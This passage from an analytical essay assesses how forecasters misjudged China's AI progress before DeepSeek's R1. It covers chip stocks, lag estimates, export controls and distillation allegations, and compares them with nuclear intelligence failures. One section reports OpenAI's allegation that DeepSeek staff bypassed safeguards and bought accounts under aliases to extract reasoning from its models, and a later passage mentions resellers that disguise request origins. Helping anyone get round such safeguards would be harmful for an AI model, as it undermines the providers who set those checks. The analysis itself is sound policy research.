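Ding's explanation in that interview was mostly organizational. He said OpenAI and DeepMind could experiment freely, while the laboratories at Alibaba and Tencent had commercial targets to meet. He also suspected that training a model on human feedback took practical engineering knowledge that nobody could learn from a paper. These were sensible factors to consider, but Ding was judging China by its big technology companies. DeepSeek, which Liang founded the following month, had a different owner and no sales targets, and is arguably an example of what happens when a Chinese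 laboratory can experiment freely.

### How much depended on chips

Eric Schmidt is the clearest example of a forecaster who relied on chips. As chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, he argued for staying "two semiconductor generations ahead" of China, Borak reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In an undated interview on his website, given after his first visit to China in three years, he estimated that the country was two to three years behind.

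By 18 November 2024, two months before R1, Eric Schmidt had changed his mind about how far China trailed the United States in AI. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he admitted to a Harvard audience that he and other experts had counted on limiting China's hardware and network speeds, which had worked only for a time. He now thought that Chinese companies had gathered enough chips and that China also had the advantage of more electricity. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to put the gap at two to two and a half years. He had changed his mind because of Alibaba's Qwen and a model named in the transcript as "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* reports that he said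 elsewhere that China had caught up within six months.

In October 2023, Schmidt told an audience at a Harvard forum that the United States was ahead of China in AI. About a year later, he told the same forum that it had fallen behind. He was right to abandon the old estimate, but he overcorrected, since the United States has led throughout by Epoch's measure.

| Date | Forecaster | Main evidence | Assessment | Result by late 2026 |
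|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt | Opinion of Chinese talent | US leads for five years, then China catches up fast | Largely right |
| March 2018 | Ding | Chip production, phone users, research, companies | China has half the US capability | Right about the leader; the ratio is hard to test |
| August 2020 | Allison and Schmidt | Products, papers, contests, talent, data | China on course to overtake within a decade | Has not happened; open until 2030 |
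| 2020 | Frey and Osborne | Lack of fundamental innovation | China unlikely to overtake | Right so far, for a doubtful reason |
| June 2023 | Toner and colleagues | Imitation, chips, economy, censorship | China years behind and not about to surge ahead | Right about the leader; overstated the gap |
| Undated, withdrawn by November 2024 | Schmidt | A visit, and faith in chip controls | China two to three years behind | Wrong |
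| August 2024 | ITIF | Papers, patents, talent, model tests | China will catch up in time | Gap is small; no date to check |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | New Chinese models, chips, electricity | US has fallen behind | Wrong |

Only Schmidt's estimate of two to three years relied mainly on a shortage of chips. He did not count chips, but expected export controls to keep China short of them. Ding's index gave hardware a quarter of the weight, and Toner and colleagues treated chips as one obstacle among several. The optimists mostly counted things such as papers, patents and graduates, and did no better. Counting hardware therefore contributed less to the error than many people assumed after R1. A more common mistake was to assess China as a whole, when the result depended on its best laboratory.

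### Use across the economy

A country can have excellent models that few of its businesses use. In September 2023, Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that analysts focused too much on *innovation capacity*, a country's ability to make new discoveries, and too little on *diffusion capacity*, its ability to spread them through the economy (Ding 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). He thought diffusion capacity mattered more for long-term growth.

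He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's rank in each group. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but its average for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. China ranked 83rd for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share.

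Some of these figures were old, such as the 2017 ranking for information technology, and none measured the use of language models. Ding's count of universities that could train AI engineers also varied, though both versions showed a large American lead. He told the Senate that 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, but in the interview that June he had remembered about 100 and 400.

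DeepSeek's success doesn't refute any of this, because a laboratory with a few hundred employees can build a leading model in a country whose factories barely use AI. Ding had already given up the claim of a long lag by 2024, acknowledging that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western competitors on certain tests. He still saw an "implementation gap", and cited a Chinese press report that many companies did not really use large models because they were expensive to adapt and performed poorly on industrial tasks. He admitted that the problem was not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 per cent of Americans said they used ChatGPT every day.

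Open-weight models reduce one of these obstacles, since a business can adapt a free model instead of paying to train one. In June 2023 Ding said that Chinese companies could not benefit from open-source development in this way, but that was out of date within a year. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point to other obstacles, such as weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, which no new model would fix. To test such claims, researchers would have to measure how many firms use AI and whether it makes them more productive.

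### Who noticed DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024. The next day, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, an issue of their semiconductor newsletter, that Chinese companies were now competitive. They stressed that DeepSeek had not copied Western designs, and called its paper probably the best of the year for the detail it shared. V2 had 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimated training compute of about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V2's performance was "not so far off".

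Patel and Nishball also checked whether DeepSeek was selling V2 at a loss. At its published speed and prices, a server with eight H800s could earn $50.40 an hour, and renting one in China cost about $15 an hour. No server is busy all the time, but even half that income would cover the rent. This suggested in May 2024 that the low prices came from good engineering and did not need a subsidy.

Others had also noticed DeepSeek before R1's release. Angelo Calvello pointed out afterward in *Institutional Investor* that DeepSeek had published more than ten papers and that programmers had been praising its models on Reddit. In mid-2024 a Bloomberg columnist wrote that one of its coding models had impressed much of the world's technology community. The *Financial Times* quoted an American AI scientist who called the design of a DeepSeek model "very unique". These examples show that the information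 was available. They are weaker evidence that people should have acted on it, because Calvello was looking for praise of DeepSeek and did not count similar praise of companies that later disappointed.

Many well-informed people overlooked DeepSeek. *The one key difference between the U.S. and China* (Chandler and Gordon, 2024), published on 17 May, eleven days after V2's release, listed four leading Chinese start-ups but not DeepSeek. The list came from a *Financial Times* article on companies worth between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion. ITIF also named five start-ups worth over $1 billion as the heart of Chinese generative AI. DeepSeek's patient funding helped its research, but none of it came from outside investors, so the company had no valuation and could not appear on such lists.

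*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that American intelligence agencies could have been better prepared. Chinese journalists had been profiling DeepSeek since 2023, describing its ambition to build artificial general intelligence and its large new office. Its home city, Hangzhou, had China's biggest scheme for subsidising computing, worth up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024.

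DeepSeek's published models, which anyone could download, were far stronger evidence than its office or Hangzhou's subsidies. An office of 1,950 square metres would not distinguish DeepSeek from hundreds of other companies, and an analyst who followed the subsidies would have found Alibaba first. It is also unclear how badly the agencies did, because what they knew is classified. The Cipher Brief acknowledges this and infers a failure from the surprise that senior officials expressed, but officials can be surprised by something their own analysts have reported if they did not read or believe the report.

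### An estimate for December 2024

Suppose someone had to estimate on 31 December 2024 how many months DeepSeek's next model would trail the best American one. They could have known that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s, and they could have read Liang's two interviews. DeepSeek had released V2 in May, a preview of R1 in November, and V3 and its paper, which disclosed 2,048 H800s, on 26 December. The estimates of 50,000 chips became widely known only after R1's full release.

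An analyst using chips alone would start with the largest training run that DeepSeek could manage:

largest run = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × share of chips used

An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H800 about 989 trillion. The estimate below assumes a 90-day training run at 35 per cent utilisation. It also uses a figure for the leading American run, extrapolated from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the largest runs then grew 4.6-fold a year, the older trend that CSIS cites, they would have reached about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2024.

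Adding CSIS's figure for better methods brings the growth to 13.8-fold a year, so a laboratory with equally good methods and 13.8 times less compute would be one year behind. In general:

lag in years = ln(American compute / DeepSeek's compute) / ln(13.8)

| Assumption | Shortest lag | Central | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s | 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s | 10,000 A100s |
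| Share used for one run | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Largest run, in FLOP | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Lag | 10 months | 17 months | 23 months |

The central estimate would put DeepSeek roughly where the leaders had been in the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available. That would have underestimated DeepSeek, but by less than Schmidt's estimate of a two-to-three-year lag. Counting the chips would have produced a better forecast than assuming that China did not have enough.

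A more accurate chip count would have helped only partly. If half of the whole stock that SemiAnalysis later described, including the A100s, had been devoted to one run, the formula would give about ten months. The larger problem is the assumed link between compute and capability. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the trend. That was almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and its base model, V3, took together, yet Grok 3 scored 138.7 on Epoch's index, slightly below R1's 139.3. R1's reasoning training probably explains part of that, and a chip count could not have predicted it.

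### Adding the organization and the models

Organizational strengths have no natural unit, so an analyst has to guess how much they matter. DeepSeek had patient funding, a stable team and researchers who seemed free to follow their own ideas. Suppose these made its training twice as efficient as a typical leading laboratory's, with a range from equally efficient to three times as efficient. Doubling efficiency has the same effect in the formula as doubling the chips, so the central estimate of the lag falls from 17 months to 14. The range widens to between five and 23 months because the analyst has added another uncertain number.

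V2 let the analyst replace part of that guess with a measurement. Patel and Nishball calculated that V2 outperformed other open models with a fifth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Meta may have been an easy laboratory to beat, so a cautious analyst might use a factor of three, with a range of two to five. That gives a lag of about 12 months.

DeepSeek's lag can be estimated without the formula by testing the newest models. V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, which SemiAnalysis notes was released in May 2024, and to the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That put DeepSeek six to seven months behind in ordinary language models. It was closer in reasoning, since its preview of R1 came about two months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. The preview was unfinished, so two months is the shortest plausible lag. An estimate of five months, with a range of two to eight, fits both results.

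| Evidence used | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 17 months | 10–23 |
| Chips and organizational signs | 14 months | 5–23 |
| Chips and V2's measured efficiency | 12 months | 2–20 |
| Tests of V3 and the R1 preview | 5 months | 2–8 |
| What happened: R1, January 2025 | 3 months | 1–4 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's reasoning models. R1 scored 139.3, between o1-mini's 136.6 (12 September 2024) and o1's 142.7 (17 December). R1 came out on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1-mini and one month after o1. If American capability rose steadily between the two OpenAI models, it reached R1's level in late October, three months before R1 came out. The scores are uncertain by about two points, which is nearly two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

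The central estimate improved by 12 months, three from organizational signs and nine from the models. Three months is a generous figure for the organizational evidence, because it depends on a factor of two that someone guessed after seeing the result. A factor of three would raise the figure to five months. If the analyst had tested V3 and the preview of R1 first, looking at the organization afterwards would have changed the estimate very little, because testing the models already measures most of the effect of good management.

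Testing is also a more practical way to find the laboratories that deserve attention. China had about 260 start-ups working on generative AI in 2024, too many for anyone to study how each was managed. Test scores would have narrowed them to a few, and V2 was near the top of one list of scores in June.

An analyst could have put DeepSeek more than a year behind OpenAI or only about a month behind, depending on which assessment of its V2 model they trusted. Patel and Nishball thought V2 was a little weaker than GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. On SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark, V2 scored 76, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024.

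Organizational evidence would have been most useful in May 2024, because test scores describe only existing models. An analyst who assumed that V2's 14-month lag would persist would have been badly wrong by January 2025. V2's new methods, its low training cost and an owner who did not need quick profits were all reasons to expect the gap to shrink, but the analyst could not have predicted from them that it would shrink to three months.

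## How observers explained DeepSeek in January 2025, and whether they repeated the nuclear errors

DeepSeek published its paper on V3, including the $5.576 million training cost, on 26 December 2024, but few investors seem to have noticed. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 per cent. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) calls this the largest one-day loss of value by any company and attributes it to doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* puts the loss at $593 billion, more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. According to CSIS, the shares soon recovered most of the loss.

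In a podcast, Economy and Zegart (2025) both recalled meetings where AI researchers were not surprised by DeepSeek, because they had followed it for some time. Zegart said it had instead surprised markets, investors and the CIA. Her account of the researchers is first-hand, but her claim about the CIA cannot be checked against the agency's assessments, which are secret.

Commentators offered several explanations within days. Many can be true together, because some explain how the model could be so cheap and others how a Chinese company came to build it.

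### Whether chips had stopped mattering

Investors who sold Nvidia shares seem to have reasoned that if a leading model needed less than $6 million of chip time, American companies had ordered far too many chips. The best evidence for this view was that DeepSeek's V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. But a company needs chips for more than one training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend as much as before or more and get a better model. Anthropic's spending since then fits his argument.

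Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued more narrowly that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips were learning to use them efficiently. V3's design partly supports this, since much of it works around the H800's slow interconnect. Amodei doubted that scarcity was the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness, because the company reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, H800 and H20), which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

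That comparison overstates DeepSeek's computing power. Amodei had said in interviews that the company had 50,000 H100s. He corrected this in a footnote, but still counted an H20 as equal to an H100 when he put the gap at a factor of two or three. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the reported stock comes to about 24,500 H100-equivalents. xAI's Colossus, the American cluster he used for comparison, would then have been four to six times as powerful, so DeepSeek was short of chips by American standards, though well supplied by Chinese ones.

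Its founder, Liang, said much the same in his 2024 interview with Waves: DeepSeek's difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate this to a Chinese audience, and his statement counts against the view that his company proved chips unimportant.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that export controls take time to have an effect, so DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was weak evidence about whether they would work. Goodrich made the same argument and added that if the United States had closed the H800 loophole sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use its older A100s, which would have made training R1 slower and harder.

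Stricter rules in October 2022 would probably not have prevented V3, because High-Flyer already owned enough hardware to train it. A100s are slower than H800s, but the company had five times as many A100s as the H800s used to train V3. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 A100s would have completed V3's pre-training in about five weeks. An actual run on A100s would probably have taken longer, because they lack the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek relied on, and High-Flyer needed some of them for trading. High-Flyer's stock of A100s supports the argument about delay more strongly than the H800 loophole does.

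Later evidence also shows that DeepSeek was short of compute. In its paper on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek conceded that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and said this was because it had used less training compute. V4 came out 15 months after R1, though DeepSeek released smaller updates in between. R1 had come out a little over eight months after V2. The *Financial Times* had reported that trouble with Huawei chips delayed R1's successor. If so, official pressure to use those chips was part of the cause, and the delay is less clear evidence of a shortage than DeepSeek's admission about V3.2.

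Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek was also short of chips when it shut out new users after R1, as Goodrich suspected.

### Whether DeepSeek had hidden its chips

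A second group of observers accepted that good models need many chips and concluded that DeepSeek must have had more than it disclosed. Alexandr Wang said it had 50,000 H100s but gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis used industry sources to estimate that it had 60,000 chips of various types. In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adopted that estimate and wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the United States had restricted by then.

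That is accurate if SemiAnalysis was right, but it sounds worse than it is. The restricted chips in the estimate were 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Chinese companies could legally buy A100s and H800s for a time, and they could still buy H20s, the other 30,000 chips in the estimate, when the committee did its research. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, had never been legal. The committee also reported that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The charges are better evidence of smuggling than a rumour, but they do not show how many chips arrived or whether DeepSeek trained V3 on them.

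The committee then investigated Nvidia. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted internal Nvidia records, according to which V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's own paper, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied them, in which case the records don't independently confirm DeepSeek's account.

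The same problem affects the letter's main accusation, that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek to train so efficiently. As proof, the letter quotes the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which DeepSeek had used in its paper to describe its own work. The phrase does not establish that Nvidia helped. Nvidia may well have done so, since it supports many customers and the committee saw documents that the letter does not quote.

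No later evidence has contradicted the figure of 2,048 H800s for V3's final run, and the model's published size is consistent with it. Observers who suspected that DeepSeek had a much larger stock of chips were probably right too. Observers went wrong when they thought either number disproved the other.

Amodei used DeepSeek's reported chip stock to argue that export controls still worked. He wrote that $1 billion worth of chips can be hidden, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Those limits now look too low. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with an upper bound of 1.6 million, and SemiAnalysis put suspicious shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia at about $11 billion in 2026. Amodei was partly right, because analysts did spot a trade of that size, but this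 did not stop the trade.

### Whether DeepSeek had copied American models

Distillation could explain both the low cost and the speed with which DeepSeek followed OpenAI. OpenAI began looking into this possibility with Microsoft shortly after R1's release, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Amodei took no position on the reports.

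The most specific public accusation is in OpenAI's letter to the House Select Committee on the CCP. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. The committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used distillation in breach of American companies' terms, and said that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases.

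OpenAI was well placed to know because it could see its own account records, but it was also a competitor. The committee published neither the records nor an estimate of how much text DeepSeek had taken. The claim about similar phrasing is the weakest of the three, because ChatGPT's answers are widespread on the web and any model trained on web pages will absorb some. DeepSeek's researchers gave roughly that explanation when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, and denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI.

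American officials have since made stronger claims. In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that independent reporting had corroborated its finding. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

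The advisory is poor evidence about January 2025, whatever its value for later models. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, but those did not cause the surprise. The list also omits all of OpenAI's o1 models, which R1 matched and which OpenAI's complaint about extracted reasoning seems to concern.

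V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If DeepSeek had taken 10 billion tokens from American models, a generous estimate of its share of the "billions" divided among six companies, those tokens would have made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training text. Distillation therefore cannot have replaced V3's pre-training, which used nearly all of the compute. It also could not have reduced the number of operations, which depends only on the size of the model and the length of the text.

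Distillation could have mattered considerably in post-training, where a small number of good examples can substantially improve a model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university project from November 2024. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to improve a large model from Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

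However, DeepSeek's published method does not need a teacher model. The algorithm rewards the model for correct answers, which a program can check, and American researchers had reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers by the time CSIS wrote about them. This shows that DeepSeek could have built R1 without copying o1, though the company may still have taken shortcuts.

American and Chinese officials disagree about distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. AsiaOne reports that American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, and that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique while saying they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. One American official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called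 it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came closer to the American official's view in a joint report in November, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

None of them offers a measurement, but Kimi K3 allows a rough check. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained it using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives dates that imply Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026, little more than five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. That is enough time to collect examples for post-training, but far too little to pre-train a large model on them. K3 also did not catch up with Fable 5, as Raschka finds that it matched the capability of American models from 95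 days before K3's release. Distillation therefore seems to have helped a model that Moonshot had already mostly built.

### Whether the result was simply on trend

Amodei thought the cost of V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have been three or four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. He judged V3 somewhat weaker than those models and estimated that this accounted for another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend.

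The figures fit his argument. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, and Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Two of the numbers are his own guesses, and he is a competitor of DeepSeek who wanted stricter export controls. But CSIS reached the same conclusion using Epoch AI's separate estimate of the trend. Later research suggests that efficiency was rising faster than fourfold a year, which would make V3's cost even less remarkable than he thought.

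He was more impressed by V3 than by R1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so companies had spent little on it, and a small amount of money still produced large gains. Several companies with a strong base model could produce something like o1, but he expected this period to end quickly as spending rose.

A trend explains why some laboratory could train such a model cheaply at the end of 2024, but not why a laboratory in Hangzhou did so before most American companies. Amodei conceded that this had never happened before.

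### Whether observers had underrated the people

Zegart and Johnston argued in their study of DeepSeek's authors that China could now train top researchers at home. In a conversation with Economy, Zegart went further and said that DeepSeek had copied American universities more than American companies, by having young people from different fields work together. She also said that DeepSeek "didn't invent" and had essentially reproduced OpenAI's performance without access to its methods. That understates what DeepSeek did, since CSIS found that some of its techniques were new.

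The best test of this explanation is how other Chinese laboratories did without DeepSeek's hedge fund or founder. By late 2026, DeepSeek no longer made the strongest Chinese models. Raschka considers Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the leading open-weight model, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking skills.

Zegart and Johnston's claim about China's supply of talent has therefore held up better than the many articles about DeepSeek's unusual culture. If Liang's management had been decisive, his competitors should have had trouble keeping up. However, they could read DeepSeek's papers, an advantage DeepSeek itself lacked in 2024.

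### How far behind Chinese models are now

Chinese laboratories should have caught up by now if chips no longer mattered, and the gap should have grown if the controls had been as effective as Amodei and Goodrich expected. The measurements fit neither prediction well.

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, at release in January 2025 | 130 days |
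| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release in July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking skills only | 6–7 months |

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as a given model to when that model's weights became public. R1's lag of 130 days is counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew by 29 days over a 29-day period because the score to match stayed the same, so any single figure needs care.

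Scores on public tests may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. Open models trail by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. The post finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. One commenter on the post had expected V4 to narrow the gap more than early results suggested it had.

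The gap at the end of 2026 is either a little smaller or somewhat larger in months than when R1 appeared, depending on the tests, but the gap in capability has probably grown. R1 scored 3.4 points below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch AI's index, whereas Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026. The leaders now improve faster, so each month of lag means a larger difference in capability. Each score is uncertain by about two points, so the exact ratio means little, but the increase is fairly clear.

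American companies' much larger stock of chips has thus not produced the long lead that supporters of the controls hoped for, but it may give them advantages that these tests don't measure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that long-run competition depends more on economics than on ability, and that companies with many users may be able to train on user feedback in ways that developers of open models can't. A company that has to turn away subscribers because it lacks chips gets less revenue and less feedback.

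### Scarcity taken as incapacity

The clearest case is Eric Schmidt, who admitted that he had counted on a hardware shortage to hold China back. The officials who wrote the October 2022 rules had counted on it too. They overestimated both the shortage and how much hardware DeepSeek needed, as Groves had overestimated both the obstacles facing the Soviet Union and its shortage of uranium ore.

But Schmidt had changed his mind two months before R1 was released. Most of the other sceptics whose forecasts survive gave reasons besides chips, such as imitation and censorship. The error was influential in Washington, but it was not the general view of people who studied Chinese AI.

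Some reactions to R1 look more like the Iraq case than the Soviet one. The WMD Commission found that analysts had treated evidence against their view as proof of deception. In January 2025, people who believed that good models need vast numbers of chips could keep that belief by supposing that DeepSeek was lying about its chips. A few commentators went further and claimed that DeepSeek had invented its results as propaganda, which researchers soon disproved by reproducing the results, according to CSIS. The suspicion that DeepSeek was lying about its chips was reasonable and probably partly true, but it resembled the Iraq case because Wang gave a number without offering any evidence.

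### Purchases taken as capability

Nobody seems to have made the Libyan mistake of equating purchases with capability about DeepSeek. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were on record, and an analyst who made that mistake would have rated the company among the five best equipped in China, which would have been a good guess. The usual error was to overlook the purchases because a hedge fund had made them.

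Some people may have made this mistake about their own side. Goodrich said that American companies had believed in a "competitive moat" and a two-year lead, and investors had paid for Nvidia's shares partly on the assumption that whoever bought the most chips would stay ahead. The evidence for this is thin, since a share price reflects many beliefs. There is better evidence that on 27 January investors switched from assuming one simple relation between chips and capability to assuming another, as analysts of Iraq had gone from missing its nuclear programme in 1990 to overrating its prospects. Schmidt similarly went from saying that China was years behind to saying that it was ahead.

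### Mirror-imaging

People who thought DeepSeek could not have trained V3 for $5.576 million were comparing that figure with what they believed American companies spent. Amodei pointed out that they had the American figure wrong too. They compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the billions that American companies spent on everything. This was more an accounting mistake than an assumption that the Chinese must do things the American way, so it does not show that anyone repeated Groves's reasoning. Investors were valuing Nvidia, and most of them had never tried to estimate what China could do.

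A better example is how some analysts looked for promising Chinese laboratories. They ranked start-ups by how much outside investors had paid, as one would in California, and so missed DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. The officials in 2022 made a related mistake about an American company when they assumed Nvidia would take the usual several years to design a new chip for China.

An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek used much the same methods as American laboratories would have been largely right. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, pre-trained its models on a huge amount of text and then rewarded them for correct answers. The Soviet Union had also followed the American route to the bomb. In both cases, observers misjudged how much time and money it would take to repeat what another country had already done.

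The doubts about Soviet science have a closer counterpart in doubts about Chinese laboratories. Herbert York thought the Soviet Union was backward, and some writers in 2020 and 2023 thought Chinese laboratories could only imitate. DeepSeek had published a new attention method by May 2024, eight months before R1, so anyone who still held this view in January 2025 had missed freely available evidence.

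### Distillation and Soviet espionage

Soviet spies gave their country's engineers information that a count of factories would not have revealed. Distillation can likewise give a laboratory information without leaving a trace in customs records. An analyst who ignores it will expect the follower to repeat the leader's whole search. Carpenter of DuPont avoided this mistake in 1945 by making his estimate conditional on the Soviets having the basic plans, and his answer was close. Someone forecasting Chinese AI could similarly give one estimate for a laboratory that can query the best American models and another for one that cannot.

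Distillation and espionage transfer different kinds of information, though. Spies gave Soviet engineers designs that showed how Americans had built the bomb. A model's answers show what it can do but very little about how its developer trained it. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A closer parallel to Soviet espionage might be a researcher who takes methods to a rival, or the use of published papers, which is legal.

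Copying is also harder for the leader to stop now, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models that others copy, whereas the Manhattan Project had no paying customers. In the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe resellers that disguise where requests come from. American companies can watch for suspicious accounts or degrade the answers they send, as the agencies recommend, but they cannot keep their best models entirely secret without giving up revenue.

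Borrowing explains some of the speed of both the Soviet nuclear program and DeepSeek, but people who dislike the result are tempted to treat it as the whole explanation. The Soviet Union still had to build and run reactors, and DeepSeek still had to train V3.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A secret weapons programme gives outsiders little to examine until the first explosion, but DeepSeek put its models online. Anyone could test V2 eight months before the panic and V3 a month before it, and could read in the papers how they worked. Later comparisons confirm that V3 performed almost as well as GPT-4o, with average scores of 94.1 and 95.5 on four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*. American agencies in 1949 could not examine the Soviet bomb programme in this way, so their failure is easier to excuse than that of anyone who should have been watching DeepSeek. Outsiders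 would lose this advantage if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing their best models.

Building a bomb also meant crossing a fixed threshold. Once the Soviet Union had tested one, analysts no longer had to estimate when it would, and the bomb remained useful even after the United States built a better one. By contrast, an AI model that matched the leading ones in January 2025 is far behind them now. An estimate of a rival's AI capacity therefore has to account for how fast both sides are moving, and it goes out of date within months.

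DeepSeek was not a state project when it built R1. The House Select Committee on the CCP disagreed, pointing to the company's home in a state-subsidised technology corridor, its links with a state laboratory in Zhejiang province and the military research of one of Liang's teachers. Many Chinese technology companies probably have similar connections, and none of these shows that an official chose what DeepSeek worked on. In a 2026 letter, the committee cited a report that Chinese military hospitals and planning units were using DeepSeek's models. But anyone can download the models for free, so their military use is better evidence of the army's interest in DeepSeek than of who controls the company. There is therefore little here for Hymans's theory of meddling dictators to explain, except perhaps the reported pressure to train on Huawei chips.

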